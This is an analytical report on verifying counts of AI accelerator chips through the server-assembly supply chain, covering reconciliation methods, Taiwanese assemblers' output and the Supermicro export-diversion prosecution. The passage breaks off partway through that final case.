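# Server manufacturers as the weakest stage in counting AI chips across the supply chain

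## How AI chips become servers, and how their counts are reconciled

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known seller is Nvidia, an American company that designs chips but owns no chip factory. Between the chip factory and the data centre, other firms mount the accelerator on a board, fit the board into a server and often join many servers into one cabinet. Traders may also resell the servers or cabinets before anyone switches them on.

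Those middle firms would matter to any agreement between governments to limit AI computing power, because each government would want to know where the others' chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because such data centres may be hard to detect and partly because they judge the chip supply chain "narrow and amenable to monitoring". They propose locating the chips at some starting point, such as the fabrication plant, and monitoring them from then on. This works only if the number of chips leaving each firm matches the number arriving at the next.

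TSMC makes the chips, but many more firms build them into servers, and some chips are diverted along the way. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, through 2025, smugglers took computing power equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to China in violation of US export controls. The wide range reflects how hard it is for anyone outside the industry to count the chips.

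### From wafer to rack

The route is easiest to follow with one product, the Blackwell Ultra GPU inside Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, a name that Nvidia's accelerators keep from their origin in video games.)

TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, prints many copies of the processor's circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as the company's wafer producers. The memory comes from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, and from the American company Micron.

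A Blackwell GPU has two dies, each about as large as lithography equipment can print in one exposure, surrounded by eight stacks of fast memory. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, joins the dies and memory close together on a shared base. Some dies and some finished packages fail testing, so the number of wafers used gives only a rough estimate of the number of GPUs produced. The number of packages that pass is the first count reliable enough to hold anyone accountable for.

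Manufacturers then mount the package on a board. Nvidia's report lists Hon Hai (a Taiwanese company better known as Foxconn), Wistron, also of Taiwan, and Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer whose main plants are in Thailand, for assembly, testing and packaging of final products. In the GB300 rack, two GPUs share a board with one Grace CPU, the general-purpose processor that feeds them data. Nvidia calls the finished board a superchip, and Wistron makes these boards at a plant in Texas, among other places. In Nvidia's more conventional servers, each accelerator sits on its own small board, called a module, and eight modules go onto a larger baseboard. Less powerful accelerators ship as cards that plug into an ordinary server.

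Two superchips, network adapters, a power supply and cooling make up a compute tray, which is a thin server. Eighteen trays and the switches that connect them fit into a cabinet called a rack. Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta (a third large Taiwanese manufacturer) and the Californian company Supermicro all build such systems.

The share of this work done by rack builders is changing. Tom's Hardware relayed an unofficial report that Nvidia would supply complete trays, with processors, memory and cooling installed, starting with Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In the GB200 generation, it had supplied only the board. Wistron told an analyst who asked about the change that it continues to handle the work, according to TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm. Both accounts could be true if Wistron builds trays under contract to Nvidia and other firms receive them finished. That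 would make counting a little easier at the last step, because a rack builder that receives sealed trays would only need to show that eighteen arrived for every rack it shipped.

*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a new tray without internal cables, whose modules plug directly into a central circuit board. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this cuts assembly time from two hours to five minutes. Presumably a module, which holds two GPUs, can also be removed quickly, and that might make the contents of a tray harder to take on trust.

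The goods then go from the rack builder to a buyer. Nvidia delivers its data-centre products as whole racks, subsystems or modules, and the *Business* chapter of the same annual report lists server brands, design manufacturers, system integrators (firms that combine and install equipment for a client) and distributors among its direct customers. So a GPU may pass from Nvidia to a cloud company in one sale, or go through three or four owners in several countries.

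Nvidia has said that more than 150 factories help make NVL72 systems. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia (2026) gives a figure of more than 350 factories in 30 countries. Both figures include suppliers of other parts, so the number of sites that ever hold an accelerator must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. An inspector would need that smaller number, which Nvidia does not publish.

### Manufacturers, brands and traders

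An original design manufacturer, or ODM, designs and builds servers that other companies sell under their own names, and also sells directly to cloud companies. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are the largest ODMs. A server brand puts its own name on the machine and is responsible to the customer for it. Dell is a brand that has ODMs do much of the building, while Supermicro is a brand that also assembles servers itself. The review site ServeTheHome notes that Supermicro designs and manufactures even the power shelves in its version of the GB300 rack. Because counting chips depends on who handles them, not whose name is on the server, "assembler" here means any firm that builds accelerators into boards, servers or racks, including Supermicro.

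Distributors and resellers buy finished servers or cards and resell them. They may never open the boxes, so a distributor can keep perfect records of the boxes it sold and still not know first-hand how many accelerators were in them.

These categories describe roles, and one company can fill several. Wistron, for example, is a contract manufacturer for Nvidia and also builds servers for its own customers. Totals can be wrong even when every report is accurate. Suppose a board maker ships 36 superchips, containing 72 GPUs, to a rack builder, which installs them in one rack and ships it. Both companies report shipping 72 GPUs, so adding up "shipments by assemblers" gives 144, although only 72 exist. Reports have to identify the site, the stage and the recipient before outsiders can use them.

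### The stock balance

For any stage over any period, the arithmetic is that of a stockroom:

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − recorded losses

For a packaging plant, "receipts" are the packages it has newly made. For every other firm, they are units that came in from outside, including customer returns. Recorded losses are units that the firm scrapped, broke in testing or otherwise wrote off. The firm has to get the closing figure by physically counting its stock. If it calculates that figure from the other four numbers, the equation will always balance, even when units are missing.

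A balance of this kind covers one firm. Comparing neighbouring firms in the supply chain requires a second number, the shipper-receiver difference, which is the quantity the sender reports sending minus the quantity the receiver reports getting. This approach is modelled on nuclear material accounting. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, requires plants to draw up a material balance and to report differences between what one facility shipped and what the next received. Nuclear plants handle powders, liquids and scrap whose weight and composition they cannot measure exactly, so a small difference is normal and inspectors must judge statistically whether it is too big. Chips can be counted exactly, so after allowing for goods in transit the difference should be zero, and any other value means a clerical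 error, a mismatch of units or a missing chip.

Take three firms over one quarter, all counting in GPU packages. The numbers are invented.

| | Packaging plant | Assembler | Distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Receipts or new production | 10,000 | 9,440 | 8,640 |
| Shipments | 9,500 | 8,640 | 7,920 |
| Recorded losses | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Closing stock | 2,400 | 1,760 | 720 |

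Every column balances. The assembler, for example, started with 1,000 chips, received 9,440, shipped 8,640 (120 racks of 72) and scrapped 40, which leaves the 1,760 in its inventory. An auditor who checked only one of these firms would find no discrepancy. But the packaging plant shipped 9,500 chips and the assembler received 9,440, a shipper-receiver difference of 60. The difference between the assembler and the distributor is zero.

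The 60-unit difference may be harmless. If a shipment left the plant on the last day of the quarter and arrived two days later, the assembler will record 60 more units next quarter than the plant ships, and the differences will cancel. If they don't cancel, someone has 60 unreported GPUs. Without the assembler's column, the discrepancy would be hard to detect. An inspector would see 9,500 packages leave the plant and 8,640 reach the distributor, and the missing 60 would be part of a gap of 860, most of it ordinary pipeline stock.

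The method also cannot detect false records that agree with each other. Suppose the assembler books all 9,500 as received, quietly sells 60 and writes off 100 as scrap when it scrapped only 40. Its closing stock is still 1,760, its balance closes, and both shipper-receiver differences are zero. The only way to catch this is to ask to see the scrap. Or suppose the assembler sends one of the 120 racks elsewhere and the distributor agrees to sign for it. The paperwork again matches, and the diversion will be found only if someone counts the racks in the warehouse and gets nine instead of ten. Matching records are therefore weak evidence when the two firms have a reason to collude, though strong evidence otherwise.

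### Fixing the unit

All of this assumed that the three firms were counting the same thing, but by default they would use different units. A packaging plant would count dies and packages, a board maker boards, a rack builder trays and racks, and a distributor whatever units are on the invoice.

| Unit | Number in one NVL72 rack | GPU packages in each |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | 1 | 72 |
| Compute tray | 18 | 4 |
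| Superchip | 36 | 2 |
| GPU package | 72 | 1 |
| Die | 144 | one half |

In the example above, the plant's 9,500 packages contain 19,000 dies, the assembler's 9,440 packages make 4,720 superchips, and the distributor received 120 racks. Honest reports of nearly the same goods therefore range from 120 to 19,000, mostly because they count different units.

At industrial scale the confusion gets expensive. Nvidia has put output of GB300 racks at about 1,000 a week, which is 36,000 superchips, 72,000 packages or 144,000 dies. In Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*, an account of the opening of Wistron's Texas plant, the planned output is "tens of thousands of boards per month". Somebody who reads "boards" as "GPUs" will halve the plant's production without noticing. (Counts of humbler things are no steadier. The Nvidia page with the weekly rack figure gives the system more than 600,000 parts in one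 paragraph and 1.2 million in another, presumably because the two paragraphs draw the boundaries differently.)

Nvidia changed how it counts GPUs twice in 2025. In March, Huang said that "Blackwell was named wrong" because each Blackwell GPU has two dies, so the NVL72 should have had 144 in its name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. Nvidia then announced the Rubin rack as NVL144. In late December it changed the name back to NVL72, according to Chu and colleagues. The planned hardware was the same throughout, with 72 packages of two main dies each. If an agreement drafted in the summer of 2025 had set a ceiling of 100,000 "GPUs", it could have allowed 1,388 racks counting packages or 694 counting dies. That twofold difference is larger than any error that smuggling through a declared assembler could plausibly cause.

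The naming of eight-module servers has been similarly inconsistent. SemiAnalysis, the semiconductor research firm where Chu and colleagues work, reported in 2025 that the B300 version would be called NVL16, with two single-die packages on each of its eight modules. TechInsights' *NVIDIA HGX B300 Benchmarking for AI Infrastructure* tested a B300 server whose baseboard was an NVL8 with eight accelerators. The term "superchip" is also ambiguous, because the board in a GB200 carries two GPUs for each CPU, while the previous generation's GH200 had one. A shipment of 1,000 superchips therefore contained 1,000 GPUs if they were GH200s and 2,000 if they were GB200s.

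The GPU package looks like the best unit for reconciling counts. It becomes a finished unit at a definite moment, when it passes its tests, and no later firm has any reason to split it. Dies are worse because the fabrication plant makes many that never become working products, and because Rubin packages contain smaller input-output chiplets besides the two main dies, so people could disagree about what counts as a die. Racks are also worse because a buyer can remove trays from them.

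Tracking boards has a practical advantage because a single GPU on a GB200 or GB300 board cannot be replaced. The GB300 kept the GB200's older board design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, which cites the *Financial Times*. A customer with one dead GPU has to return the whole board, which holds two. If the assembler logs the return as one failed GPU, its count will be off by one from then on. A workable record would probably list each board's serial number with those of its two GPU packages, so that staff can scan the board and count the packages.

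Epoch AI's H100-equivalent measures computing power, so a newer chip counts for more than an older one. That suits a limit on total computing power, but it is a poor unit for checking a delivery, because the conversion rate depends on the type of calculation. Chu and colleagues put a Rubin GPU at about 3.5 times its GB200 predecessor in the low-precision number formats that Nvidia now favours, but only about 1.6 times in the older 16-bit format. Two inspectors could therefore agree on every serial number in a warehouse and still disagree by a factor of about two on its computing power, so it is better to count packages first and convert afterwards.

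### Complete, accurate, checkable

With the unit settled, any firm's count faces three questions.

A complete count includes every accelerator the firm handles at every site, including spares, returns, demonstration machines and scrap. Companies usually keep records to get paid, so the units nobody pays for are the most likely to be missing. A firm can give an exact figure for everything it sold and still leave out 500 boards in a repair depot.

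A count is accurate if the recorded number matches the actual hardware. Errors may be honest, such as a wrong conversion from trays to GPUs, or deliberate, like the inflated scrap figure above. A total can still be correct after a firm swaps new accelerators for old ones, so serial numbers are more useful than totals.

Someone outside the firm can check its count only with evidence that the firm does not control, such as the supplier's shipping records, a customs entry, an inspector's own count or a response from the chip itself. Nvidia's annual report describes one such checkpoint. In February 2026 the US government granted a licence for small sales of H200 chips to particular Chinese customers. The licence requires the chips to be inspected in the United States before shipment. Whatever the inspection covers, it means that someone other than the seller and the buyer sees the chips.

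The third question matters most for an international agreement, since the parties will start out suspicious of each other. A careful firm's counts are no use to a rival government that can't inspect its records. That government would learn more from a sloppy firm that opens its stockroom, because outsiders could at least measure the errors.

### What "weakest" would mean

Chips are harder to count during server assembly than at the stages before and after it. In packaging, the stage before, few firms can work at the necessary scale, the chips leave in one standard form, and two companies with opposed interests both track the number because one bills the other for it. In a data centre, the chips stay in place. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count them, install cameras to make sure none leave, and can return to recount if the first count is doubtful. At an assembler, goods arrive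 in one form and leave in another, and the stock turns over constantly, so a recount a month later would find different chips.

That makes assembly a plausible candidate for the weakest stage. For it to be the weakest, it would also have to be true that more accelerators could go missing undetected at assemblers than at packaging plants or data centres, and that the neighbouring stages could not make up for the gap. If packaging plants published the serial number of every GPU they packaged, and data centres published the serial number of every GPU they installed, comparing the two lists would eventually reveal a missing chip without the assembler's help. The assembler's records would then speed up detection and show where the chip went missing.

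Data centres and distributors could also be the weakest stage. Data centres are easy to count only if someone has declared them, and Scher and Thiergart's reason for tracking chips is that undeclared data centres may be hard to find. Distributors can divert servers after the assembler has counted them. If a trader sends servers on to a forbidden buyer, the chips are lost even though the assembler shipped honestly and its count is complete, accurate and open to inspection.

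## Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron: what the largest assemblers can count

If any assemblers can produce counts that other governments could rely on, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron probably can. They build most of Nvidia's racks, and all three have run electronics factories for decades. They also earn so little on each rack that losing a few GPUs would wipe out the profit. An inspector who could trust just these three companies' counts would have most of the assembly stage covered.

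### How much each firm builds, and where

The three firms account for 80–90% of demand for Nvidia's rack systems, according to KGI's *Robust training & agentic AI demand to drive power, thermal, & optical* (2026), a brokerage report on Taiwanese hardware makers. Morgan Stanley's *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in April 2026* (2026) estimates each builder's rack output for one month. The shares, GPU figures and remainder below are calculated from the bank's rack estimates.

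| Builder | Racks, April 2026 | Share | GPUs, at 72 a rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | 3,700 | 45% | 266,000 |
| Quanta | 2,100 | 25% | 151,000 |
| Wistron | 1,300–1,400 | 16–17% | 94,000–101,000 |
| Remainder | 1,100–1,200 | 13–14% | 79,000–86,000 |
| All | 8,300 | 100% | 598,000 |

The remainder presumably comes from smaller builders. It looks minor as a percentage, but 80,000 GPUs a month is nearly a million a year.

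Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, told CNBC in October 2026 that the company has about 40% of the world's AI server market and could reach 45% in 2027 and 50% within a few years, according to 凤凰网's *富士康董事长刘扬伟* (2026), a Chinese news portal's account of the interview. That market includes servers with other companies' chips, and the 40% could be a share of machines or of sales.

The case for relying on three firms has a gap, because the 80–90% figure applies only to Nvidia's racks. KGI expects manufacturers to ship more than 70,000 racks of Google's TPU v8 and 40,000–50,000 racks of Amazon's Trainium3 in 2026. Together that is more racks than Nvidia's, though racks of different chips are not equivalent. Foxconn and Quanta build racks for Google, and Wiwynn, a Wistron affiliate, builds them for Amazon, so mostly the same companies are involved.

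The plants are harder to identify than the shares. NVIDIA says components for Vera Rubin racks come together at 25 factory sites in Taiwan. Some of those sites may never hold an accelerator, but the figure suggests that an inspector in Taiwan would have dozens of places to visit rather than hundreds.

Foxconn is also building factories in Mexico and Texas to make AI servers for Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026). TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reports that Foxconn is spending US$136 million to expand AI server capacity in Mexico. The company plans to reach 2,000 racks a week in the United States, according to Outlook Business' *Foxconn Eyes 'High Double-Digit' AI Server Growth; Focus on Production Capacity*. Morgan Stanley's April estimate works out at about 1,900 racks a week for all manufacturers worldwide,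 so Foxconn's American plants alone would exceed the industry's spring 2026 output.

The Texas plant will also mass-produce modular containers of Vera Rubin hardware from early 2027, according to the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES (*鴻海搶頭香 德州廠2027年初量產NVIDIA Vera Rubin模組化AI貨櫃*, 2026). The containers are meant to avoid the years it takes to build a conventional data centre. They give anyone counting chips one more unit to convert, and make it harder to distinguish a product in transit from a data centre in operation.

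Wistron's best-documented plant, in Fort Worth, Texas, makes superchip boards for Nvidia. Quanta has factories in Taiwan, the United States, Mexico and Thailand, but it doesn't publish a breakdown of AI racks by site. Any list of sites would also go out of date quickly. Foxconn, for example, aims to raise its capital spending by more than 30% in 2026 (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico*). An agreement would therefore have to require the firms to declare new sites before the first accelerator arrives.

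### What a factory records for its own purposes

When a customer returns a faulty machine or a supplier recalls a bad batch, an electronics factory has to know which machines contain the affected parts. It tracks serial numbers because it would lose money without that information.

In the usual method, a worker scans the barcoded serial number on each arriving superchip board to add it to stock. At the tray line, another worker scans the tray's barcode and then the two boards going into it, which links the boards to the tray in the factory's database. The tray then goes to a test station. When it powers up, software reads identifying numbers from the GPUs and stores them with the temperatures, error counts and pass or fail result. At the rack line, the same kind of scan links eighteen trays to one rack, which is then tested before shipment.

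The test log is better evidence than the barcode scan. Anyone can stick a label on an empty box, but a GPU has to be present and working to complete a test. (A dishonest factory could still copy an old log, so an inspector would want to watch some tests or repeat them.)

One rack, with its trays, superchips and GPUs, has 127 serial numbers in all. If Foxconn builds 40,000 racks in a year, the complete list has about five million entries, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. The cost of storing serial numbers is therefore not a serious reason to leave them out of an agreement.

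Such records usually go wrong during repairs. Suppose a finished rack fails its test and a technician swaps in a spare tray. If nobody updates the link between tray and rack, the database will still list the removed tray's four GPUs in a rack bound for Oregon while they sit on a repair bench in Mexico. The shipment record will then be wrong even though the factory's total is right.

In November 2026, foreign media reported that a GB300 rack had turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and suspicion fell on Gigabyte, a smaller Taiwanese assembler. Gigabyte checked the serial number and said the rack was a sample machine it had shipped to a Malaysian customer at the end of 2025 with US export permission, according to DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026). If that account is right, an assembler much smaller than Foxconn could identify one rack and its buyer about a year after shipment.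 But Gigabyte's records ended at the buyer, and they helped only after someone had found the rack in Shanghai. The public also has only Gigabyte's account of what the records contain.

### Revenue every month, accelerators never

Taiwan requires its listed companies to publish their revenue every month, more often than most countries do, but they do not have to publish how many accelerators they handled.

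Revenue is a poor substitute for a count of GPUs. TVBS reported that in the first quarter of 2026 Wistron had sales of NT$846.3 billion (US$26.5 billion) and Quanta had NT$809.2 billion (US$25.3 billion), so ranking them by sales would put Wistron slightly ahead. But Morgan Stanley estimated that Quanta shipped over 50% more racks than Wistron in April. The mismatch is probably due in part to Wistron's sales of boards to Nvidia, which add to its revenue but not to its rack count.

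Server counts do not help much either. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026), servers bring in about 84% of Quanta's revenue, and AI systems account for about 80% of that server revenue. S&P forecasts that Quanta will ship 3.64 million servers in 2026, but most of those must be ordinary servers if TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) is roughly right that all manufacturers together ship somewhat over two million AI servers.

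Foxconn comes closest to publishing a unit figure. It forecast "high double digit growth" in AI rack shipments for 2027, the only 2027 growth rate in its published materials according to EconoTimes' *Foxconn Forecasts High Double-Digit Growth in 2027 AI Rack Shipments* (2026). Converting that rate into a number of racks requires a 2026 starting figure. Published forecasts for 2026 run from 65,000 to 80,000 racks for the industry, and if Foxconn keeps its April share of 45%, it will build 29,000 to 36,000 of them. If "high double digit" means anything from 50% to 99%, its 2027 output could be anywhere from 44,000 to 71,000 racks, a difference of about two million GPUs.

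### Consignment and buy-and-sell

Even exact revenue figures would not be enough to count the chips, because assemblers obtain them in two ways. Under buy-and-sell, the assembler buys the accelerators and resells them inside the finished rack, so its revenue includes their price. Under consignment, the customer owns the accelerators throughout and pays the assembler only for the other parts and the work.

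In this example, an assembler delivers 100 racks. The prices are invented, but the total is realistic. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) forecasts that NVL72 racks will be worth more than US$710 billion in 2027, up 214% from 2026. Dividing the implied 2026 value by published rack forecasts gives about $3 million a rack.

| 100 racks | Buy-and-sell | Consignment |
|---|---|---|
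| GPUs delivered | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Accelerator boards | $250 million | not billed |
| Other parts and labour | $60 million | $60 million |
| Assembler's profit | $10 million | $10 million |
| Revenue | $320 million | $70 million |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 3.1% | 14.3% |

The assembler handles the same GPUs and makes the same profit, but its revenue is more than four times as high under buy-and-sell. An analyst who saw $70 million in revenue and assumed buy-and-sell prices would conclude the firm had built 22 racks.

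A mixture of buy-and-sell and consignment is worse, because revenue can fall while output rises. If the firm builds 150 racks in the next quarter, 80 under buy-and-sell and 70 under consignment, its revenue is $256 million plus $49 million, or $305 million. Revenue has fallen by 5%, although GPU output has risen by half.

Foxconn has told investors that consignment is better for its gross margin, DIGITIMES reported. Quanta said it expected some projects to move to consignment in the second half of 2026, though it is unclear how many, according to Morgan Stanley analysts Kao and Yen (2026). Quanta's gross margin fell from 8.58% in the second quarter of 2024 to 6.85% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Borecraft's blog post *AI server ODMs are running into awkward math*, which attributes the decline to the rising price of the chips and memory passing through the accounts. A shift to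 consignment could reverse that decline without any change in production.

Price changes can also make revenue a misleading measure of GPU volume. TrendForce expects a Vera Rubin rack to cost about twice as much as a GB300 rack, though each contains 72 GPUs. An assembler that switched its whole output from GB300 to Vera Rubin under buy-and-sell could roughly double its revenue without handling more GPUs.

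Who owns the chips also affects who checks them. Under buy-and-sell, the chips are the assembler's inventory, so its financial auditors have a reason to inspect a sample. They have less reason to do so under consignment, where the chips belong to the customer, but the customer has its own record of what it sent to the factory and will complain if the racks contain fewer chips. Consignment may therefore be better for reconciliation, since two companies with opposed interests track the same chips while they are inside the plant.

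### Two estimates of the same year

In the absence of official counts, analysts estimate rack shipments, and they disagree.

| | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Racks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGI | 25,000 | 65,000–70,000 | GB and Vera Rubin |
| Morgan Stanley | about 29,000 | 70,000–80,000 | GB200 and GB300 |

The figures for 2025 differ by 4,000 racks, or 288,000 GPUs. Each of those GPUs is more powerful than an H100, so the difference in computing power exceeds Epoch AI's low estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025.

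The 2026 ranges cover different products, although they touch at 70,000 racks. KGI's total includes the 5,000–10,000 Vera Rubin racks it expects to ship initially. Without them, KGI forecasts 55,000–65,000 GB racks, which does not overlap with Morgan Stanley's forecast. The midpoints of these two ranges are 15,000 racks apart, or more than a million GPUs.

Timing probably explains some of the gap. If an assembler finishes a rack in December and ships it in January, the year it falls in depends on whether the analyst counts output or shipments. At the April 2026 rate, moving the cut-off by two weeks shifts nearly 4,000 racks. Production was slower at the end of 2025, so timing could explain much of that year's gap but perhaps not all of it. The two firms may also count the smaller builders differently.

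A deeper cause is the quality of the evidence. *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in November* (2025) explains that Morgan Stanley lowered its 2025 estimate from 28,000 to 27,300 racks in December 2025, mainly because of what Quanta's managers had said about growth on an earnings call. By May 2026 the bank's figure for 2025 had risen to about 29,000, an increase of 1,700 racks, or about 122,000 GPUs. The analysts are doing reasonable work with hints from managers, but nobody could use these estimates to audit the assemblers, because the estimates depend on information from the assemblers themselves.

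### One company, two subsidiaries, 8,000 GPUs

The assemblers could solve that problem by publishing their own counts, if they avoided counting the same chips twice. A board maker and a rack builder can both report the same GPUs, and so can two subsidiaries of one company.

Suppose a Taiwanese subsidiary builds 1,000 trays with four GPUs each and sends them to its sister company in Mexico, which puts them into racks. Each company accurately reports that it assembled 4,000 GPUs, so a government that adds the reports together will conclude that the group handled 8,000.

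A better form would separate transfers inside the group from transfers to and from everyone else. Eighteen trays fill a rack, so Mexico can complete 55 racks with 10 trays left over.

| GPUs | From outside the group | From sister company | To sister company | To outside customers | Closing stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 3,960 | 40 |
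| Whole group | 4,000 | cancels | cancels | 3,960 | 40 |

When a corporate group prepares its consolidated accounts, it already removes sales between its subsidiaries so that it doesn't count the same revenue twice. Foxconn's accountants would find it easy to do the same for GPUs that move between its subsidiaries.

The group total in the bottom row would not be enough for an agreement between governments, however, because they would need to know which country the chips are in. Mexico's government, for example, has an interest in the 40 GPUs on its territory, but the total does not show where they are. Each site would therefore have to report separately and name the site at the other end of every transfer.

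The trays could also go uncounted if the Taiwan site leaves them out because it sold nothing to an outside customer, and the Mexico site leaves them out because it regards trays from a sister company as parts. The reports would then omit 4,000 GPUs, even though no one meant to hide them. The form also needs a line for trays at sea when the quarter ends, since they are in neither site's stock.

Honest mistakes of this kind can be fixed, but deliberate misreporting is harder to catch because the sender and the receiver have the same owner. If a Taiwanese plant sends 990 trays and its sister plant in Mexico signs for 1,000, the group loses nothing, and no outside company has a reason to complain. Customs declarations in Taiwan and Mexico would be a useful outside check if they recorded GPU numbers as well as crates and values.

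### Who builds the Vera Rubin tray

Double counting would be easier to avoid if every GPU passed through one kind of sealed unit early in assembly. Nvidia's reported move to supplying complete Vera Rubin compute trays might have that effect, if it has happened.

Nvidia has probably centralized the assembly of its server trays, and Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron probably build them. The evidence is second-hand but comes from several sources. J.P. Morgan described a plan in which Nvidia contracts directly with a manufacturer for trays, according to Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*. Tom's Hardware itself guessed that Foxconn would be the main supplier, followed by Quanta and Wistron. Supply-chain sources named the same three companies to Lee and Hsiao, in *Nvidia to centralize AI server assembly with select manufacturers*. SemiAnalysis has also said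 that these three firms hold the automated capacity for building Rubin trays, according to stock-llm-wiki's *Vera Rubin Computex 2026 report*, a set of investors' notes.

Nvidia would have sensible reasons for a single tray design. The Rubin board is complex and expensive to design, and each GPU draws 1.8 kilowatts or more, up from 1.4 in Blackwell Ultra, which makes cooling mistakes more serious. With a single design, server companies would not each have to solve those problems.

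Some doubt remains about which companies build the Vera Rubin compute trays. In March 2026 the tray design was still not final and Nvidia was seeking more suppliers, according to Wang's *Vera Rubin compute tray design unfinalized as Nvidia pushes supply diversification*. Wang's sources were component makers, so Nvidia may have been looking for component suppliers rather than tray builders. Nvidia's list of companies in full production with Vera Rubin includes Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron alongside Dell, Supermicro, Aivres and many others, but it does not separate companies that build trays from those that receive them. By August, Foxconn had shipped its first racks to Microsoft, and Quanta and Wistron were increasing production, according to 三立新聞網's *Vera Rubin第四季出貨 進補台廠9檔*, a Taiwanese news report.

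If the three firms build all the trays, the natural place to count GPUs moves upstream from the rack to the tray. In the Blackwell generation, an inspector following boards into servers had to deal with every company that built trays. With Vera Rubin, the three tray makers would record each GPU as it went into a tray, including the GPUs in racks that Dell or Supermicro later sold. Their records would cover close to 100% of NVL72 production, compared with about 86% for their own racks in April 2026. The roughly twenty server companies on Nvidia's list would mostly have to account for trays.

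Nvidia would also have its own figures for the boards that went into the tray maker and the trays that came out, because it would supply the boards, buy the finished trays and sell them on. That would be an improvement over having two subsidiaries sign for each other's goods.

But the counting point would still be in assembly. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron own the tray plants, so an agreement that left assemblers out would lose it. A tray count is also only as reliable as the seal on the tray. The change does little to help count chips in conventional eight-GPU servers, which do not use these trays, or Google's and Amazon's chips.

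### Good records that outsiders cannot test

The best argument for trusting the three firms' internal counts is that the firms need accurate counts to protect their own profits. Server manufacturers earn margins of about 2–3% when they build for large cloud companies, according to SemiAnalysis' *How Dell Is Beating Supermicro*. In the worked example above, the accelerator boards in a rack cost $2.5 million, or about $35,000 per GPU, and the assembler's profit on the rack was $100,000. Losing three of the rack's 72 GPUs would eliminate that profit.

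That incentive gives the firms a reason to know the number, but not to share it. They have some reason to keep it private, because a list of serial numbers by customer would reveal how fast Microsoft or Google is expanding. The incentive also does not stop a firm from choosing to divert GPUs itself. If a manager sells them off the books for more than they cost, the company does not see them as a loss.

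Subcontracting complicates a count based on three firms. Wistron makes boards that go into other companies' racks, and smaller firms are taking on complete systems. Pegatron, another Taiwanese manufacturer, began producing GB300 racks in Texas in early 2026, according to Borecraft's *Pegatron and Wistron see AI server growth lasting past 2026*. Liu says Foxconn's capacity is full for at least the next year and a half, which gives customers in a hurry a reason to go elsewhere. The three firms' share could therefore fall just as an agreement was starting up.

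Customers check what they bought and auditors check what the company owns, so neither tries to count every accelerator at every site. Many of the plants are in Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations, so international inspectors would need a special arrangement to enter them.

In April 2026, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron together handled about 515,000 GPUs in Nvidia racks. At that rate, if they overstated scrap by one GPU in a thousand, about 6,000 a year could go missing, a small number compared with Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling. If they overstated it by one in a hundred, the total would be about 62,000 a year, enough for a large undeclared data centre. Inspectors therefore need to see the scrap bins and repair depots, where a false entry of that size would be easiest to hide, but they do not need to verify the companies' records down to the last chip.

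## The Supermicro prosecution: a server count that could not be relied on

In August 2025, compliance staff at Supermicro audited a customer in Southeast Asia to check that it still had the servers it had bought. They counted 2,107. US prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China, and that inspectors saw replicas both then and at a US government check in December 2025.

Outsiders cannot verify the records that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron keep. People did check in person at Supermicro's customer, but if the allegations are true, those checks did not produce a reliable server count.

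### Two indictments, one plea, no verdict

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed the first indictment, which accused three people of conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia GPUs to China without a licence. On 8 December they replaced it with a superseding indictment that added a fourth defendant, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

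| Defendant | Role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Supermicro co-founder and senior vice president; left its board in March 2026 | Pleaded not guilty; due in court in May 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office | At large |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker | Pleaded guilty; sentencing in September 2027 |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Chinese owner of several companies | Newly charged; at large |

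Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the March allegations. Liaw and Chang allegedly had executives at the Southeast Asian customer, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, which allegedly sent them on to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a value for those sent to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege it was at least $510 million.

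The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought, but news reports often merge the two sums into "$2.5 billion of smuggled servers". Prosecutors describe Company-1 as a pass-through, so they may believe that most of its purchases went to China.

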